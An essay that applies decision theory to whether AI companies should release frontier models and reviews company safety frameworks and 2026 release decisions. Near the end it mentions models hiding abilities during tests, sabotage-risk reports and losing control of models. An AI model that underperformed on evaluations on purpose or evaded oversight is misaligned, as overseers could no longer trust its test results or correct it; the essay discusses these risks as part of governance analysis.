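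No AI company knows its probabilities the way a lottery operator does. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from preferences too. If you would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, you presumably think the first is more likely. Savage's most important axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same outcome in some state, your choice between them shouldn't depend on what that outcome is. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy this and a few other axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, along with a utility function. So a company that follows the axioms acts as though p has a definite value, even if it says p is unknowable. If it chooses full release in the table, it is acting as though p were below 0.38%. But the axioms only require consistency, so a company that is consistently overconfident can satisfy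 all of them.

Each axiom has critics. The usual defence of transitivity, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up where they started, but poorer. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that you should refuse every gamble that might lead to it. Many people reject this when the outcome is their own death and the prize is $10, although they would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

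The economist Maurice Allais gave a counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yet the second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 has been removed from both options.

Some theorists conclude that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. They value an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. If the weight is the probability of doing at least that well, the result is ordinary expected utility. A more cautious person might use the square of that probability. In the release table, squaring lowers the cut-off for full release from about 0.38% to 0.16%, and the cut-off for restricted release from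 about 5.5% to 2.7%. A person who gives no weight to uncertain improvements considers only the worst outcome. This is why Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes maximin as an extreme form of this weighting.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald brought maximin into decision theory, and in 1950 he thought it generally reasonable for an experimenter without prior probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls later used it in political theory. He argued that people choosing social arrangements without knowing what place they would occupy in them would guard against ending up in the worst place.

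In the release table, the worst outcomes are −10,000, −1,000 and 0, so a company that uses maximin withholds the model. The company doesn't have to estimate p, which helps if it has no estimate. But it would also withhold the model if it knew that the chance of catastrophe was one in a trillion, or if a successful release were worth a million points instead of 100.

Ignoring likelihood also means that an unrelated disaster can change which option maximin favours. Suppose a disaster worth −20,000 would accompany limited misuse whatever the company did. The values in that column become −20,050, −19,980 and −20,000, and maximin now leads to restricted release. The company would risk causing a catastrophe to gain 20 points in a state it may think very unlikely.

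Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Bonanno (2021) explains it in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*. In each state, an option's regret is the most that any option would have yielded minus what that option yields. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Safeguards hold | Limited misuse | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
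| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 0 | 70 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Restricted release | 40 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Withholding | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The company withholds again, but this time it has counted the benefits it would miss. However, the result can depend on options the company doesn't choose. Suppose it adds publishing the weights to its list, with values of 1,500, −500 and −100,000. The largest possible regret is now 1,500 for withholding and 1,440 for restricted release, so the company switches to restricted release. Adding publication changes the choice even though it is the worst option on the list, with a possible regret of 100,000.

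Minimax regret also assumes that the company will eventually learn which state it was in. A company that withholds a model may never find out whether the safeguards would have held. Bonanno proposes that people feel regret only if they know another option would have turned out better. Under that definition, withholding carries no regret if the company never finds out. This fits experiments that Bonanno reviews, in which people tended to prefer options that kept them from learning what they had missed. The definition may describe people's feelings accurately, but avoiding regret by not finding out seems a poor reason to withhold a model.

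### When the probabilities are vague

Companies rarely know as little as maximin assumes. They may have test results, expert opinions and records of earlier models, but still be unable to settle on one value of p. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg called this condition ambiguity. It arises when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and his examples include the results of research and development.

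Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. You also choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. People often choose red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Both of the chosen bets have a known chance of winning, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black-or-yellow.

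These people weren't using maximin either, since every bet has the same worst outcome of $0. Carelessness alone doesn't explain their choices, because Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stuck with theirs after seeing the conflict with the sure-thing principle.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), some years before their theory of case-based decisions. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under each one, and ranks the options by their lowest expected utility. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning is worth 1, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red-or-yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. The rule therefore favours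 red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, which are the common choices.

In the final version of their paper, published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler also gave the rule its own axioms. They kept Independence only for mixtures with outcomes that are the same in every state, and added uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, the chance of winning is equally unclear whether you bet on black or on yellow. But if you toss a coin to decide which to bet on, your chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because any shortage of black balls means more yellow ones.

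Suppose the company's advisers agree only that p in the release table lies between 0.1% and 2%. The lowest expected values over that range are −109.5 for full release, 36.8 for restricted release and 0 for withholding, so the company chooses restricted release. If another adviser persuades the others that 10% is possible, the lowest value for restricted release falls to −48 and the company withholds. On this table, the rule amounts to maximising expected value using the highest p that anyone takes seriously, so the company has to make the difficult decision of whose estimates to take seriously.

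A milder rule, which Ellsberg favoured, averages the lowest expected value with the one based on the company's best estimate, and gives the best estimate more weight the more the company trusts it. If the best estimate of p is 0.2% and the range still runs up to 2%, the company would need to put about 90% of the weight on its estimate before full release came out ahead. (Robust decision-making, which looks for options that do tolerably well under many assumptions, responds to the same problem.)

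*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes caution about vague probabilities from a plain wish to avoid bad outcomes, which someone can have even when the probabilities are clear. A company could ask which of the two it has. Better testing should make it bolder if it was worried about vague probabilities, but not if it minds disaster more than it values success.

### A rival who releases anyway

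AI companies often argue that holding back achieves little if a competitor doesn't. In the table, a rival with weaker safeguards could change what withholding yields in the last column from 0 to −2,000:

| Option | Safeguards hold | Limited misuse | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 100 | −50 | −10,000 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

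The expected value of withholding is now −2,000p, which is below restricted release's 58 − 1,060p at every p. Expected value supports full release up to about 0.38%, as before, and restricted release beyond that. Maximin also selects restricted release, because its worst outcome, −1,000, is now the least bad of the three. The largest regrets are 9,000 for full release, 40 for restricted release and 1,000 for withholding, so minimax regret selects restricted release too. Withholding can't be best under any of these rules, because restricted release does better in every column.

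These results depend on how the rival's harm, the −2,000, combines with the company's own. The table assumes that a restricted release would make the catastrophe less severe than if the rival alone released a model, perhaps because defenders could use the company's model to repair the damage. If the rival's harm were instead added to the company's, the last column would read −12,000, −3,000 and −2,000, and all three rules would give the same answers as they did without the rival, with the same cut-offs for p. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is therefore a reason to release a model only if the release would reduce the harm, or if some of the harm it would have caused is no longer added once the rival releases. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world in which rivals' models already exist.

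The company's decision may also change the probabilities, as Amodei argued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Savage's sure-thing principle is plausible only if the states are independent of the options. For example, a smoker may enjoy life more by smoking, whether they live long or die young, but this doesn't justify smoking, because smoking makes dying young more likely. Similarly, withholding a model might slow the race and make a catastrophe less likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% after a restricted release and 2% after withholding, the expected values are −48 and −40, and withholding is best after all. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory that allows for this by letting each option have its own probabilities.

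### Precautionary principles

Regulators worried about new technologies often appeal to a precautionary principle, which favors caution when a threat is serious and the science is uncertain. In weak versions, uncertainty does not justify failing to act against a serious or irreversible threat. Strong versions, according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle*, also cover lesser threats and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

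Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version gives no guidance because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In the rival table, for example, each option might end in catastrophe, so a regulator who banned any option not shown to be safe would ban full release, restricted release and withholding. Withholding escapes the ban in the original table only because every entry in its row is zero. In reality, withholding could also end in disaster if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic.

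The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by narrowing the principle. Gardiner recommends maximin only under three conditions from Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face alternatives that could have unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic, which keeps people from blocking a policy by imagining a disaster. Hopster, who defends precaution as a rule for decisions where cost-benefit analysis fails, says that scholars seem to agree on this last requirement, if on little else.

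In the original table, a company that has no idea what p is and wouldn't much mind losing 100 points meets Gardiner's conditions, so it should withhold. A company that expects the model to cure diseases may mind a great deal, in which case the principle doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply in the rival version, where the best minimum is −1,000 and anybody would care about doing better. Gardiner's principle therefore avoids forbidding everything, but it gives no guidance to a company in a race, which may be the company that most wants advice. The journal article *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and suggests that a few practices from navigation capture them better.

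Other defenders treat precaution as a rule for setting up a decision rather than making one. The decision-maker should look hard for further options and describe the outcomes in detail, and may then use any decision rule. In the rival table, this might add a fourth option, such as releasing the model only to people who defend computer networks. This reading is sensible, and Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to it, but somebody who maximises expected value could accept all of it.

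A more radical defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bartha, DesRoches and Steel among others, gives up Continuity. The decision-maker compares options by their risk of catastrophe and considers ordinary benefits only to break ties, so no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson objects that where harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health, trivial differences in value can then override everything else. A rule of this kind has to set a threshold for catastrophe. If the threshold is a million deaths, the rule implies that the millionth death matters more than any number of the others, which is hard to believe.

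### Tiny probabilities

People who maximise expected value have the opposite problem, because they must count a vast outcome however unlikely it is. Nicolas Bernoulli described a puzzle of this kind in 1713. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the game's expected value is infinite, yet almost nobody would pay even $1,000 to play.

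Pascal's mugging is a modern relative of Pascal's wager. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you with an enormous amount of happiness. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but whatever tiny probability you give it, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call it fanaticism to be willing to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

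The same thing happens in the release table if the catastrophe is human extinction. Say the company values extinction at −10 trillion after a full release and at −1 trillion after a restricted one, since restriction might make even this outcome less severe. Withholding is now best unless p is below about 6 in 100 billion, and no test could show whether it is. But the model might also prevent extinction. If the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion and the benefit is 1 trillion, it adds 100 points to restricted release, more than all the ordinary benefits together. The decision would then depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

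There are several ways to stop tiny probabilities of enormous losses from dominating an expected value calculation, but each has a drawback. One is to limit utility, so that beyond some point outcomes can hardly get better or worse. The company would then have to treat a disaster near the limit as almost as bad as one many times larger. Another, which dates from the eighteenth century, is to round very small probabilities down to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several contemporary philosophers who support this. But small risks add up. If every company ignores risks below 1 in a million, 2,000 releases that each carry a risk of 1 in 2 million would create a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 that no company had counted.

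One can also accept the conclusion. People wear seat belts against unlikely crashes, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone deserves attention by any ordinary standard. Many people who worry about AI think catastrophe is far more likely than that, so their concern doesn't depend on fanaticism.

### Who writes the list?

All of these rules depend on how the company lists the possible states. The simplest rule for choosing without probabilities, which goes back to Laplace, treats every listed state as equally likely. With the original three states, restricted release averages about −307, so the company withholds. But someone who favors release could split "safeguards hold" into 17 states, one for each customer who might sign up first. With 19 equally likely states, restricted release averages about 2 and beats withholding.

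Critics have long held this against Laplace's rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has the same weakness. The proof uses three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before state 2 was split, A yielded 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while B yielded 1 and 2. Swapping the states turns one into the other, so A and B were equally good. If splitting a state makes no difference, they still are. B and C are also equally good, because swapping states 1 and 2b turns one into the other. So A and C must be equally good, yet C is at least as good as A in every state and better in state 2a. To avoid this contradiction, a rule has to reject an assumption that looks obvious. Maximin,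 for example, is unaffected by the split, but only because it treats A and C as equally good.

The company can't list states it hasn't thought of, and there may be many of these with a new kind of AI model. It could add a column for "something else", but it would have to give each option a value in that column. If it uses maximin, those values may settle the decision. If it maximises expected value, it also needs a probability for the column. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest basing such judgements on how often people in similar situations have met with surprises, which brings some case-based reasoning into the calculation.

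### Should anyone trust the numbers?

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people shouldn't take rough estimates of expected value literally, even if the estimates are unbiased. A rough estimate is weak evidence, and one should combine it with what one already knows about similar options. If both the prior belief and the error follow a bell curve, and similar options are worth 0 on average, the adjusted value is

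estimate × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true values among similar options, and E is the variance of the error in the estimate. Suppose the true values typically lie within about 50 points of zero, so V is 50², or 2,500. A careful study estimates one option's value at 60, with a typical error of 20, so its adjusted value is about 52. A rough calculation estimates another option's value at 600, with a typical error of 600, so its adjusted value is only about 4. On this view, it makes sense to ignore the mugger, because the estimate behind a fantastic promise is so unreliable that it should hardly change what you believed before.

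The argument is strong for charities, where an evaluator can look at hundreds of others. It is weaker for frontier AI, because people disagree about whether outcomes as bad as −10,000 happen, and a bell curve with a typical spread of 50 implies that they practically never do.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimated value usually turns out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85. With ten options, it will average about 1.5. A company that picks the highest-scoring of many release plans should therefore expect that plan to be worse than its score suggests.

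Defenders of explicit numbers can accept all of this. Karnofsky's adjustment is itself an expected value calculation that uses more of the evidence, so the lesson may be to calculate better. Karnofsky answers that the proper adjustment is usually too hard to write down, so people do better to rely partly on judgement and to prefer well-grounded options. That seems right for most real decisions, including those about AI, where the inputs are much less reliable than in these examples. But a company that releases a model on judgement alone is still accepting some level of risk, and without explicit numbers its critics will find it harder to say where they disagree.

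A company can also use these numbers to decide whether to look for more evidence. In the original table with p at 1%, the best option is restricted release, with an expected value of 47.4. If a perfect test revealed the true state, the company could release the model fully if the safeguards were going to hold, restrict it if there was going to be limited misuse, and withhold it otherwise. Those choices have an expected value of 95, so the test is worth up to 47.6 points. A company that uses maximin would refuse to give up even 1 point for the test, because it might reveal a catastrophe, and the company would then withhold the model and end up at −1 instead of 0. Real tests are far from perfect and worth less. Still, a perfect test is worth more than 13 points for any p between 0.1% and 10%, so a company that could only narrow p down to that range would know enough to give up 10 points for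 it.

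## How do AI companies decide whether to release a model?

AI companies publish policies and give reasons for particular decisions, but they rarely publish the probabilities and values that decision theory calls for. The stated reasons may not be a company's actual reasons, but they show which arguments it is willing to defend.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It said it would not publish the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. In November OpenAI published the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence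 of misuse.

OpenAI pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long argued about what to publish, and then used its own earlier releases as cases. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before, so what happened after one release was fairly good evidence about the next. OpenAI gave no probability of harm and set no threshold in advance.

The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI couldn't take back the weights it published. It would have learned of a serious harm only after making it possible. Small steps work if trouble starts small and shows up within a few months, which was probably true of spam. That is less likely with a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because the first clear sign of misuse might be an outbreak.

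In August 2019 two recent graduates also published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained by following OpenAI's description. By November, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, people could already get a rough version of it.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic tried to settle such questions beforehand. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute.

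The policy was a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic called each required set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, with higher levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause. At first it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noticed in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this promise was gone by the March 2025 version.

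In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that staff would build safeguards faster because they would treat them as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments the evidence and ask them to require the same safeguards of everyone.

Anthropic described the policy as a promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels". That is a ceiling on risk, although Anthropic never put a number on it. Under a ceiling, a model's potential benefits, such as curing diseases, can't make up for too much risk.

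The promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This much broader wording covered ordinary competition, so from then on Anthropic's commitments depended on what its rivals did.

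### When nobody can tell whether the "if" has happened

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These include filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

Anthropic had not established that the model was past the threshold. Anthropic writes that its models could pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

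In such cases Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway, in effect following a precautionary rule that puts the burden of proof on the company. Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option has little force here, because the rule required only some extra protection and Anthropic still sold the model.

The decision was also easier because the safeguards were affordable. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the model really is past the threshold. They are worth having if the chance that it is past the threshold is above 0.1%, so the company doesn't need to settle whether that chance is 10% or 60%. If the only way to prevent the same loss is a pause that costs $200 million, the break-even point rises to 20%, and the company does need to know which it is. An ambiguous test result is therefore a much bigger problem when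 the required response is expensive.

The same thing happened with AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed case about the risks of misalignment if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which was again a precaution that took fairly little effort.

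### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. The main argument of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is about collective action. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. A company that promises to keep its own risks low whatever its rivals do could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

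Anthropic also gave practical reasons: governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged its own top standard for securing model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that if a threshold triggers a very costly safeguard, a company has a reason not to declare that it has reached that threshold.

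The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ little for weapons that terrorists could already make with expert help. Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation, which calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

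For models that dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds. Its recommendations for the industry include security that would hold off well-resourced attackers, and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

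Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding goals that the company grades itself on. In February, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everything outside bounty hunters could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

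Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall and marginal risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic has since made several smaller revisions. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it later gave the trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the same structure. In it, Anthropic says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs from the point of view of the world at large. This replaces the old ceiling on risk with a weighing of benefits against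 costs, under which a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. The current policy is closer to expected-value reasoning than the first policy was, but it contains no more numbers than the first did.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have let less careful companies take the lead. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency instead, which they think was best. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they value the Risk Reports for covering some models that the public cannot use.

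They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn more attention to the danger than a paragraph in a report will. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything in return, and point out that Anthropic largely assesses its own work.

Their case for the third option seems right on honesty, but it is weaker on incentives, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that the marginal risk is small. The board and the trust now have to approve that argument, but Anthropic is just as tempted to make it.

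### The other companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also start from capability triggers. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. It requires safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability, and during development for a model with a Critical one. Google DeepMind calls its triggers critical capability levels. If a model reaches one, a company body must find its safety case adequate before general release.

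xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on how a model behaves once its safeguards are on. One limit is that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. Another is that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test of honesty. An outsider can check limits like these, which is an advantage over a phrase like "severe harm". But a rate of 1 in 20 doesn't by itself tell anyone how likely an attack is.

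Google DeepMind comes closest to using the vocabulary of decision theory. Its September 2025 framework defines several triggers by whether a model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the definition doesn't specify a probability or a loss. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't give an acceptable probability of such harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also refers to expected harm, which it calls low for known misalignment.

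This is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most also kept phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what they will do. The scores predate version 3.0, involve judgement, and measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

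Companies also commonly consider what their rivals do. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is similar.

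### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can already download a model that can produce instructions for attacking a power station, a second company that withholds an equally capable model prevents almost no harm and denies its customers the benefits. Expected-value reasoning supports looking at marginal risk, since only the differences between a company's options matter to the choice.

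The baseline for marginal risk consists of earlier release decisions. Each model a company releases becomes part of the baseline for the next one, much as a court judgment becomes a precedent. This makes marginal risk a form of case-based reasoning, even in a document that mostly talks about risk. The typical argument is that similar models are already available, so the company may release this one too.

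A legal precedent carries weight because a court decided it with some care, and a higher court can overrule it if it was wrong. A model release, however, enters the baseline whether or not it was wise. If a reckless company publishes a dangerous model's weights, that release lowers the marginal risk of every similar model afterwards, and nobody can delete all the copies to undo it.

Judging each release against existing models could let risk drift upward. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% a year, and two companies both allow any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing models. They take turns, and each makes five releases that use up the whole allowance. The chance rises to 1.1% a year, eleven times what it was, even though every release followed the rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively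 weaken standards in this way. Casuists had the same problem when they moved by small steps from justifying killing in self-defence to justifying killing over an insult.

The baseline doesn't have to get worse, because it includes defences as well as threats. If companies use each new model to repair software before attackers can exploit it, there may be fewer flaws left to attack when the next model arrives. Whether that happens depends a good deal on who gets access to each model first.

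One way to prevent drift is to fix the baseline at a date. In the example, a reviewer who compared every model with the world before the first release would have stopped the second. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The company asks whether a model could replace one of a small number of leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed baseline becomes less informative over time about what a particular release changes, because withholding the model wouldn't restore the world of 2023.

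Anthropic publishes the overall risk next to the marginal risk in its Risk Reports, which also lets readers see drift. They could see a total of 1.1% even though the latest step added only 0.1 percentage points. But the policy lets Anthropic go ahead even when it thinks the total is too high, so somebody else would have to act on the figure.

### Mythos and the November delay

Anthropic's largest decisions of 2026 came after it had given up the pause commitment. In October Amodei listed nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”* that one was to delay the general release of the Mythos-class models, which Anthropic first had in February. Anthropic let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, and released them generally once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.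 Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing this.

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions of the model, while Anthropic released Mythos to a limited audience first. Limiting the audience is safer when the company keeps the weights, because it can cut off a customer's access. It also gives defenders a head start. That head start is most valuable while nobody else has a comparable model, but by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

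No written trigger seems to explain the decision. Version 3.0, which Anthropic published the same month it first had these models, contains no threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund noticed that it had dropped its references to them. Anthropic apparently judged that this model needed better safeguards than it had. Amodei gave his account months later, in reply to a critic, and it would be natural for him to stress the caution. But the restriction is documented, and it shows that a company can hold a model back without a rule requiring it to.

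In November, Anthropic crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but this obliged it to do rather little. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. That would mean two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve about 81-fold.

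Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR had found it plausible that the mid-July models were already past the threshold. Relying on a forecast is sensible because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it, but outsiders can't run a test to check the forecast.

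Under the old design, crossing a threshold meant that Anthropic had to apply the required safeguards or pause. Under version 3.4, crossing a threshold activates Anthropic's own plans, none of which requires a delay. Anthropic still announced a delay on 30 November. The delay's stated aims, safer weights and better alignment, are close to what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at this threshold.

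Anthropic used its discretion to do some of what a rule might have required. It also chose the length of the delay, which ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. The separate pause on general releases has a slightly firmer condition, because Anthropic found that its misuse filters fell short of what it thinks more capable models need. It hasn't given a probability for either.

The wait before using a new model for AI research shows how much the collective-action argument matters in practice. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. According to Nolan, Amodei wants rules that apply to everyone to require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next one.

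### Can careful choices make the risk small?

These decisions make sense only if a developer's care changes the odds. Amodei argues that it does, rejecting the idea that the outcome is a fixed roll of the dice. In his account, whether somebody can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can be "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

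Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that careless developers can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution are enough for superintelligence.

Collman and colleagues, whose criticism appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series but represents only their own views, go further. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and guarded against those, without estimating the chance that they had missed one. They also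 tended to treat a test result as the upper limit of a model's abilities. It is only a lower limit, because a model might hide an ability during a test, or someone might later find a better way to bring it out.

They demand explicit numbers, even if these are guesses. They want companies to estimate the chances that they will fail to foresee a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or fail to contain it, and to say what total they would accept. They point out that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. NASA has a much better record to estimate from, but that doesn't excuse a company from giving its own estimates.

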